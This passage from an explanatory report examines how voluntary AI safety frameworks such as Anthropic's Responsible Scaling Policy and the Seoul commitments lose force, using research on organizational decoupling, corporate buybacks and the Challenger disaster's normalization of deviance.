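# Why sincere staff write unenforced AI safety commitments, and how organizations drift from them

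## What a voluntary AI safety commitment is and how it can lose force

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to limit the dangers of its own systems where no law requires it to. Since 2023, the most detailed promises have come in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. These are severe capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September of that year. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*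 (2025).

Several of these companies later failed to meet, reinterpreted or rewrote parts of their commitments. In this report, "drift" means this gradual loss of a commitment's force. It can happen even when the people who wrote the commitment meant it.

### One commitment taken apart

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defined it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a commitment that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out rules that governments could later adopt, and that developers would learn which protections they needed by when. The format also offered a compromise to people who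 thought dangerous capabilities were decades away, since they expected it to require little more than running the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, contains a good example of a voluntary commitment. The commitment begins with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it takes effect. A model crosses the threshold named CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This help is judged against what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. In footnotes, Anthropic conceded that it was unsure exactly where to set the threshold and that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

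Staff run a full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one they fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in tuning and prompting have accumulated. They map the routes an attacker might take and test a version of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might remove that training. They also forecast how much the results could rise before the next assessment. If staff cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed it. This default is a strength of the design, though someone still has to decide what "sufficiently" means.

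Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, which Anthropic grades into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more dangerous capabilities. CBRN-3 requires ASL-3. At that level, Anthropic must make its deployment defences robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not against a state programme that targets Anthropic specifically. The company expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on this level of security.

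Pausing training is a last resort. If the safeguards are not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If those fail too, Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights, and stops training any model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security measures are in place. Anthropic added that, with interim measures available, the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

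Anthropic wrote all of this itself, and people inside Anthropic judged whether the company complied. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made "the ultimate determination" about thresholds and safeguards, then informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. One of these two officers also decided what the text meant where it was ambiguous. About once a year, an outside reviewer was to check whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The two officers proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust.

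An escape clause in a footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

Other frameworks are looser. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework listed thresholds but let the company choose the safeguards for each one case by case. It also allowed "additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, as an alternative to a pause. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds, eight contain conditions for halting development, and all twelve contain provisions for changing the policy.

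### The White House and Seoul commitments

Two sets of joint promises underlie the individual frameworks. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, guard unreleased weights and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on social harms, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. None of the eight included a threshold or a pause. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already released. The companies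 intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations.

The Seoul commitments went much further. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to them, including all seven from the White House list as well as xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model exceeded them. "In the extreme", signatories promised not to develop or deploy a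 model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

The signatories also promised to adhere to these commitments, to assign people and resources to them, and to report publicly on how they were carrying them out. They could withhold details whose release would increase risk, or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Under a sentence near the top of the Seoul text, their approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. This covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise to halt. A signatory that weakened its framework and explained why could therefore plausibly argue that it did not break the text, although one that missed the deadline did.

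### Who could enforce a framework

Four things might make a company keep such a promise when doing so is inconvenient: law, contract, its board, and its reputation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a useful three-part test of accountability from political theory: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences.

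No statute required the early frameworks, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that broke a public commitment might face Federal Trade Commission action for deceptive practices. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI set similar requirements. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and lets each company decide what its framework contains.

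The frameworks were declarations to the public, not contracts with another party that could go to court. Anthropic's policy mentions commercial contracts only when describing what the Responsible Scaling Officer checks against the policy.

Anthropic's directors received the test reports and voted on amendments, and METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks. But a board can approve a weaker policy instead of refusing it, and its members are responsible for the company's survival as well as its safety. Anthropic has since strengthened the outside check a little. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Trust can require an external review of the company's risk reports.

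That left reputation as the main means of enforcement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards a greater risk to the company's reputation, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. But reputation can enforce a commitment only if outsiders can tell that something went wrong, and most of what they know comes from the company. By Rost's standard, the early frameworks gave the public some information but gave no outside body the power to impose a consequence.

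### Breach, reinterpretation and revision

A commitment can lose force in three ways. Suppose a company's policy requires a bioweapons test before the release of any new model.

- **Breach** is not doing what the text requires: the company releases a new model in March and runs the test in April.
- **Reinterpretation** is reading the text so that it asks for less: the company decides that a faster version of last year's model is not "new" and releases it untested.
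- **Revision** is changing the text: the company replaces "before release" with "within ninety days of release" and then keeps to the new wording.

Gallagher sorts recent cases in much the same way, into ignoring, evading and changing the rules. Outsiders can use dates to prove that a company ignored a rule. Evading a rule by reinterpreting it usually leads to a dispute about wording that no independent body can settle before the model is released. Changes to the rules are the easiest to document, since companies tend to publish the new text, but the hardest to call violations, because the policy itself allows them.

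People disagree about whether a promise is a commitment if its author can rewrite it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's essay on Anthropic's 2026 revision, one commenter argued that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky writes in the essay that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, though he grants that readers could easily have taken it for a case of "binding ourselves to the mast". The commenter's standard seems too strict. A revisable rule still constrains executives somewhat, because to escape it they must propose a change, win a board vote and publish the new text under their own names. This constraint is much weaker than a contract, and its value depends on whether anyone inside or outside the company is prepared to object.

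### What "sincere" means

Here, a commitment is sincere if the people who wrote it intended it to be followed. Sincerity therefore belongs to people rather than companies, and different people may later change the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made its original commitments. People can also write a sincere commitment without expecting the text to last. Karnofsky wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he had always expected a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically.

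Intentions can't be observed, so the evidence for them has to be indirect. The best evidence is a company's spending on its commitments, especially before anyone is checking. In a passage quoted in the Carnegie Endowment article, Anthropic reported that its security and testing teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. This is the company's own account, but hiring leaves traces that others can check, and a policy meant only for show would not require it.

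Karnofsky's 2024 article already recommended escape clauses for the case where less careful rivals race ahead, so he did not invent that argument to excuse the 2026 revision. But in the LessWrong thread, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic staff had said that the policy did bind them to the mast. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in claims of this kind but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen. One person's memory of private conversations is weak evidence. If it is accurate, though, it suggests that some staff believed the policy promised more than its text did. That belief would be a sign of good faith, but a promise can also fail because the people describing it think it is stronger than it is.

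The last kind of evidence is how the people involved acted when the commitment became hard to keep, including whether they delayed a release, reported a violation, argued against a change or resigned over it. Their later explanations deserve less weight, because by then they have a decision to defend.

### Rival explanations

Organizational sociology offers three accounts of how sincere promises can lose force, none of which requires anyone to lie. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice. Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. Symbolic compliance means responding to a law with visible structures and documents that may change little in practice.

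One simpler explanation is that the promise was publicity from the start, and the people who wrote it never expected to keep it if that required real sacrifice. If so, we would expect the company to spend little on safeguards before the promise comes due, and its staff to argue little when it lapses.

The company may also have learned from experience and improved its policy. Anthropic (2026) described its February revision this way, saying it drew on more than two years' experience of what had worked and what had not. Learning should lead a company to tighten some commitments and loosen others, and Anthropic's changelog contains both kinds of change. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the threats in question did not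 warrant covering them.

The third rival explanation is competition. Anthropic also gives this reason, arguing in Version 3.4 that if one developer pauses while others press on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers behind frontier models will not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns. If competition is the main cause, companies should drop the promises that cut most into returns when rivals draw close, and keep those that have little effect on them. This explanation is compatible with sincerity, and it overlaps with the learning explanation, since a company may learn that it cannot keep its promise and stay competitive.

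These accounts are hard to tell apart using the available record, which is mostly policies, changelogs, announcements, statements by current and former staff, and system cards, the reports that companies publish with a model to describe its test results and safeguards. These documents show what changed and the official reason for it, but seldom the alternatives that people argued for. The record also overrepresents policy changes and violations, because the Midas Project's public tracker logs them and journalists look for them. A release for which a company ran every promised test on time makes no news, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their commitments.

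## Schools and share buybacks: the gap between formal policy and practice

The idea of decoupling comes from research on American schools. In the 1970s the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan studied school districts that followed detailed rules on who could teach, how to classify pupils and which subjects to cover, but made little effort to find out what the pupils learned. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) turned this pattern into a general theory, which explains how people can adopt a policy, believe in it and still work in an organization that does not follow it.

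### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The theory distinguishes an organization's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure consists of departments, job titles, programmes, goals and written policies. Earlier theorists, following Max Weber, held that such structures spread because large organizations need them to coordinate complicated work. But field researchers kept finding organizations where people often broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. If formal structure does so little to coordinate the work, the need for coordination cannot fully explain why organizations keep adding to it.

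Meyer and Rowan thought the rest of the explanation lay in what outsiders expect of an organization. Laws, professions, courts and public opinion all supply ready-made ideas of what a proper organization should have. The two sociologists called these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that they work. For example, a large company needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces the rules.

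An organization gains legitimacy by adopting the structures expected of it. Investors, employees and government agencies then assume that it is properly run and keep supporting it. The structures also protect managers after a failure. For example, managers can show shareholders an economic forecast as evidence of prudent planning, even if nobody read it. In an extreme case, American school districts that follow the rules on credentials and subjects keep their pupils and public funding almost regardless of how much the pupils learn.

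These structures often conflict with the work. General rules can fail to fit particular situations, as when a government curriculum does not suit the children in the room. Rules from different sources also contradict each other, and several levels of government and individual teachers may all believe that they decide what a school teaches. If an organization refused the rules, it would lose support, and if it followed them rigidly, the work would suffer. Admitting that its structure does not fit its work, or promising to reform, would discredit the structure it has now.

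Organizations therefore tend to keep their formal rules but let practice vary. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients without tracking cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Close inspection would only produce a public record of inconsistencies, so managers minimize it or turn it into a formality. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees usually cooperate by accepting credentials and official categories at face value.

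Such an organization keeps running because its members assume good faith. They avoid awkward questions, overlook anomalies and trust that their colleagues are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan insist that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, sometimes by breaking the formal rules. A superintendent who believes that teachers follow the curriculum and a teacher who quietly adapts it for a struggling class may both be acting honestly. The gap between policy and practice lasts because neither has much reason to look for it.

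The 1977 paper illustrates its theory with examples but does not test it, and it ends with a list of studies that other researchers could carry out. Meyer and Rowan left open whether decoupling is harmful overall, because an organization whose members act in good faith might do better in the long run than one under constant inspection.

### Incentive plans that nobody used

Testing the theory required data on both policy and practice in many organizations. James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied American corporate governance, where both are on public record. Large investors were pressing companies to show that executives served shareholders. Many companies responded by announcing long-term incentive plans, which pay executives in shares or cash only if the company meets performance targets over three to six years. Chief executives had reason to dislike these plans, which put more of their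 pay at risk. Later filings showed whether a company had made any awards under its plan.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. Many adopted an incentive plan and then used it little or not at all. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had performed badly. Early adopters were more likely to put their plans into practice, while later adopters seem to have wanted the legitimacy that a plan had come to confer.

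In a later study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) examined whether investors noticed. They looked at 197 plan adoptions, including 102 that companies never implemented. They measured how much more each company's share price rose than they would have expected for companies of similar risk. They also separated announcements that presented the plan as a way to align executives' interests with those of shareholders from announcements that did not. The table gives the average extra return over the two days ending on the day the company mailed the announcement to shareholders.

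| | Company used the plan | Company did not use the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement stressed shareholders' interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Announcement did not | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors reacted alike at first, since they could hardly know which plans would go unused. About a year later, the extra return was 1.96 percent for companies that hadn't used their plans and 1.59 percent for the others, so investors had not penalized the companies that failed to follow through. The wording of the announcement affected the share price more than whether the company used the plan.

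An unused plan also seems to have relieved pressure for other reforms. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive also chair the board, which is supposed to supervise the chief executive. In the three years after adopting a plan it did not use, a company's odds of separating the two posts in a given year were less than half those of a company that had adopted no plan. It was also slower to add outside directors. Westphal and Zajac controlled for the board's existing power, but their measure may have missed some of the chief executive's influence, and a chief executive who can shelve a pay plan may also be able to block a reform directly.

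### Share buybacks

A share buyback programme is a written policy, approved by the board, that lets a company buy a stated number of its own shares. Investors like buybacks because they return cash that executives might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. But a programme usually sets no date for the purchases, and a company can announce a programme and buy nothing.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied buybacks at 412 large and medium-sized US companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 buyback programmes, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after adopting a programme, companies bought an average of 9 percent a year of the shares still available under it.

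They then tested what predicted a low figure. They rated chief executives as more powerful if they had served longer than the other board members, had been in office when more of those members were appointed, and also chaired the board, and if directors owned little stock. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less. Companies also bought back less if one of their directors sat on the board of another company that had left a buyback or an incentive plan largely unused, and this link was stronger if their own chief executive was powerful. A director who had seen another board neglect an announced plan without penalty could pass that lesson on. Companies that had neglected an incentive plan themselves also tended to neglect buybacks later.

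These effects are real but small. In the main model, when a chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, purchases were about 0.4 percentage points a year lower, compared with an average of 9 percent. Most of the variation between companies must have other causes. A shortage of money is probably not one of them, because companies with higher cash flow per share carried out slightly less of their programmes.

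Companies with more institutional ownership, a control variable in the main model, completed less of their buybacks. This was unexpected, because large institutional investors had called most loudly for policies of this kind. Westphal and Zajac suggest that investors with large stakes are easier to satisfy with a symbolic policy because they find it hard to sell and are keen to see formal signs of good governance. Meyer and Rowan had expected something similar when they wrote that outsiders, too, avoid inspection.

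The two pairs of researchers differ over motive. Meyer and Rowan describe people who maintain a gap between policy and practice in good faith, while Westphal and Zajac describe executives who protect their control over money and learn from experience that they can. The data cannot settle this because they record only companies' purchases and awards, not anyone's intentions. A chief executive might announce a buyback sincerely and later find what looks like a better use for the cash.

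But the buyback studies do suggest how sincere staff can write a policy that their company neglects. Corporate staff draft a buyback programme and the board approves it, but carrying it out takes cash that the chief executive would rather control. The drafters can fully intend the company to buy back the shares. The chief executive later decides whether it does, and has more to lose from the purchases than they do.

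### When talk replaces action, and when action misses the goal

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization theorist, went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that organizations facing incompatible demands can meet some with talk, others with decisions and others with action. A city council might give environmentalists a climate plan and motorists a new road. Brunsson uses "hypocrisy" as a technical term that does not imply anyone is lying, since different people may produce the plan and the road, each believing in their own part.

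Brunsson argues that a strong statement can make the matching action less likely, because the statement satisfies the people who were demanding the action. The 1998 incentive-plan study is some of the better evidence for this, since companies with unused plans went on to make fewer of the other reforms that investors wanted. If the same happened with AI, a published safety framework could reduce the pressure for outside regulation even if the company did little to carry it out. But a statement can also give critics something to hold a company to. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether anyone compares the statement with what the company has done.

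In the buyback case, the company does not buy the shares its policy says to buy. A company can also carry out a policy in full and achieve little, because what the policy requires has little to do with the goal. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell called this means-ends decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). For example, an AI company might run every test in its framework, on time and with qualified people, but the tests might be too easy to reveal the danger they are meant to detect.

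Bromley and Powell argued that this second kind of gap is becoming more common. Auditors, regulators and campaigners now check whether organizations carry out their policies, so a policy that nobody carries out has become harder to sustain. Checking whether a policy works is much harder, especially when its goal is distant or difficult to measure. Organizations respond by hiring specialists, producing reports and repeatedly reforming their procedures, which uses resources that might have gone to the goal itself.

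Means-ends decoupling is probably the more dangerous of the two for people who care about a policy. Staff who skip a required test usually know they skipped it, but those who run a weak test may feel they have done their duty, and they have put real work into it. So spending on a commitment is good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence that the commitment reduces risk.

### How staff can close the gap

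András Tilcsik found a case in which decoupling undermined itself, although Meyer and Rowan had described it as a stable solution. *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) examines a government agency in a post-Communist country that came under pressure to allocate its budget by a formal, rule-based method. The agency's leaders had built their careers under the old system and distrusted the new one. They adopted it on paper and went on allocating money at their own discretion.

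To keep up appearances, the agency hired staff trained in the new methods who could produce convincing budget documents. Many of these newcomers believed in the methods and took the paperwork seriously. As older officials left and the newcomers grew in number and influence, the agency began to allocate money as its documents described. This is called recoupling, in which practice comes back into line with a policy that had been largely formal.

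The case shows that a policy adopted for appearances can still bring people into an organization who will later enforce it. Enforcement depended on what the staff believed and how much authority they had, and both changed through hiring and departures. The reverse can presumably happen too. If the people who believe in a policy leave or lose authority, those who remain may keep producing the documents without letting them affect decisions. Tilcsik studied only one agency, however, so we cannot infer how often this happens.

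Recoupling can also be painful. Sociologist Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an urban elementary school where teachers had long had considerable freedom in their classrooms. A new principal took the official language of accountability literally and began to monitor their work. Teachers no longer knew what was expected of them, and some organized against the principal, who was only enforcing what the school system already claimed to value. An employee who insists on following a neglected policy as written may meet similar resistance, and colleagues may blame that person for the trouble.

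### The objection that decoupling explains everything

Critics can fairly complain that the term "decoupling" can be applied to any gap after the fact. Every organization falls short of its policies somewhere, and calling each shortfall decoupling neither explains it nor makes a claim that evidence could disprove. Much of the early research was open to this complaint because, as Westphal and Zajac point out, it consisted mainly of case studies, which described gaps in detail but did not predict where they would be larger or smaller.

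Any particular gap may also have an ordinary explanation. The 2001 paper concedes that one could draw up "an almost endless list" of reasons for not completing a buyback, such as a price war, a lawsuit or an unexpected research project. But it argues that such events should strike companies more or less at random, rather than cluster where chief executives dominate their boards or spread between companies that share a director. The researchers found both patterns in uncompleted buybacks across hundreds of companies, after controlling for size, debt, cash flow and performance.

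This is a good reply because the study could have contradicted the theory by finding that powerful chief executives completed as much of their buybacks as weak ones. The reply works less well for AI companies. Only a dozen had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, too few for this kind of statistical analysis, and their internal decisions are much harder to observe than share purchases. A fairer test is to compare parts of the same company's policy. If decoupling is occurring, the company should keep some promises less well than others, in ways the theory specifies in advance.

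### What decoupling predicts for a safety framework

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organization produces. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. An AI company faces both situations. Its customers can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but nobody can readily observe an attack that its safeguards prevented. So we should expect the company to manage its models' performance more tightly than its safety promises, even if its staff care about both.

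The theory also predicts that such a company will allow little inspection of results. The company may welcome outsiders who check whether it followed its procedures, as Anthropic did with a yearly review that left out whether the results were safe. Limiting a review in this way doesn't prove that practice fell short, but it makes a shortfall harder to find. If a company gave outside testers wide access and published their unflattering conclusions, that would be evidence against the theory.

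The wording of a framework should follow what outsiders expect. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organizations in one industry would have similar formal structures but quite different practices. The published frameworks do share many elements, but companies would also copy one another if the elements were simply good ideas. Better evidence would be wide differences in what companies with similar frameworks test and protect. The incentive-plan research also suggests that companies that wrote a framework after the Seoul summit, when one was expected, should on average have wider gaps between policy and practice than those that acted earlier.

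The gap should be widest where following the policy requires the largest sacrifice. Running tests and publishing a system card take staff time, strong security takes much more, and a pause risks revenue and the company's position in the industry. Under decoupling, companies would therefore mostly keep testing and reporting, while the pause commitment would affect their decisions least. If the buyback findings carry over, the gap should also be wider where the chief executive dominates the board, and it should grow after a company neglects one promise without penalty.

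Competition between companies would produce much the same pattern of costs, so that pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right. If competition is the cause, commitments should weaken as rivals draw close. If decoupling is the cause, companies may leave costly promises unfulfilled even when no rival is close, provided that nobody checks, and closer inspection should narrow the gap between policy and practice even under heavy competition.

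A company that gains legitimacy from an impressive promise has a strong reason to leave the promise in place and quietly do less. If it publicly replaces the promise with a weaker one, it gives up some of that legitimacy and closes the gap by lowering the policy to meet the practice. A public revision is therefore poor evidence by itself that the company had decoupled its policy from its practice. Better evidence would be what the company did, and whom it allowed to inspect its practices, while the old promise was still in force.

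## The Challenger launch: how repeated exceptions became acceptable

In Meyer and Rowan's schools, the gap between policy and practice lasted because hardly anyone looked for it, but NASA, the American space agency, did look. After space shuttle flights, engineers took apart the recovered rocket boosters, measured the damage to their seals in thousandths of an inch and discussed it in formal reviews. They repeatedly found damage that the design did not allow for, and each time concluded that the next flight would be safe. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of the next decade studying how this happened, and called the process the normalization of deviance.

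### What the seals had to do

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it, sealed each joint, and putty in front of them kept hot gas away. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. If the primary failed to seal, the secondary would seal the joint instead.

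In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas even to touch the rings. A 1977 NASA rule also required shuttle systems of this kind to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end successfully after one failure in the system. The secondary ring was there to meet that rule.

In a 1977 pressure test, four years before the first flight, the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of together, which loosened the rings just when they needed to seal the joint. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, objected to the design in several memos. NASA and Thiokol fitted larger rings and thicker metal shims but kept the joint.

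In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Several managers involved believed the secondary ring would still work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly.

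### The flight record

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth. The table lists some earlier flights on which engineers found damage and how NASA and Thiokol dealt with it.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What engineers found | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Blamed holes in the putty; left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
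| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Eroded primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, which a ring could survive |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot behind primary rings in both boosters; first heat damage to a secondary ring | Called the cold exceptional and the damage consistent with past flights |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inches; secondary ring eroded by 0.032 inches | Blamed a weak leak test and doubled its pressure |
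| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas past the primary rings in two joints between segments | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |

The February 1984 analysis set the pattern. Engineers had once asked whether gas would reach the rings at all, but now they asked how much rubber a ring could lose. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure, which left a margin of about 5 percent over the worst erosion that Thiokol thought possible.

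The ring from April 1985 had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one never had. The leak test before launch had missed the fault because putty could hold back the test pressure and hide a bad ring. Testing at a higher pressure was a sensible remedy, but it also blew holes in the putty that could let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Engineers had found damage in the joints between segments on only one of the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure in those joints in early 1984, they found it on more than half of flights. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted proof that the rings could seal.

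In July 1985 Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a formal status for serious unsolved problems. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for six flights in a row. That same month Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force to find a fix, but progress was slow, and in October another Thiokol engineer opened a report on its troubles with the word "HELP!" An August briefing at NASA headquarters had recommended faster work on the seals and concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

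### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a conference call with NASA, and the main session began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Boisjoly argued that cold, stiff rubber might not move into the gap quickly enough. In a Thiokol bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal moving away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

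According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, NASA's staff challenged this reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

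Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. Lund later testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas contractors normally had to prove that they were ready. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

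Both sides missed a simple analysis. They compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. The joints between segments had damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

The two highest levels of shuttle management never heard about the dispute. Mulloy called the shuttle programme manager at about 11:30 that night to discuss the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. He thought the issue belonged to his own level of management and that his team had resolved it.

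### Vaughan's explanation

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The official report led many readers to conclude that managers had knowingly taken a safety risk to stay on schedule. Vaughan thought so too at first, and chose the case as an example of organizational misconduct.

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how archival research changed her mind. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial supposed rule violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. The Presidential Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but a NASA waiver was a signed document permitting an exception after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable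 risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle because NASA required engineers to judge whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable.

She also found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves accepted the damage in earlier analyses. Before that night, even Boisjoly had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. Each time engineers found new damage, they first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. When the next flight returned safely, their conclusion became a precedent. Vaughan therefore called the disaster a "mistake, not misconduct", and attributed it to three mechanisms working together.

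**The production of culture** is how the people working on the boosters came to share a belief that the joints were safe. The evidence reached them in pieces. A damaged flight might be followed by several clean ones, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage seemed to have a cause unlikely to recur, such as record cold. Once damage became frequent, it looked normal to them.

**The culture of production** is the set of outside pressures and professional habits that made it seem reasonable to keep flying, so nobody had to order engineers and managers to put the schedule first. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget, and NASA's leaders sped up launches to secure future funding. Engineers are trained to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. One booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes took far more of his time than O-rings, because when a parachute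 failed, an expensive booster sank.

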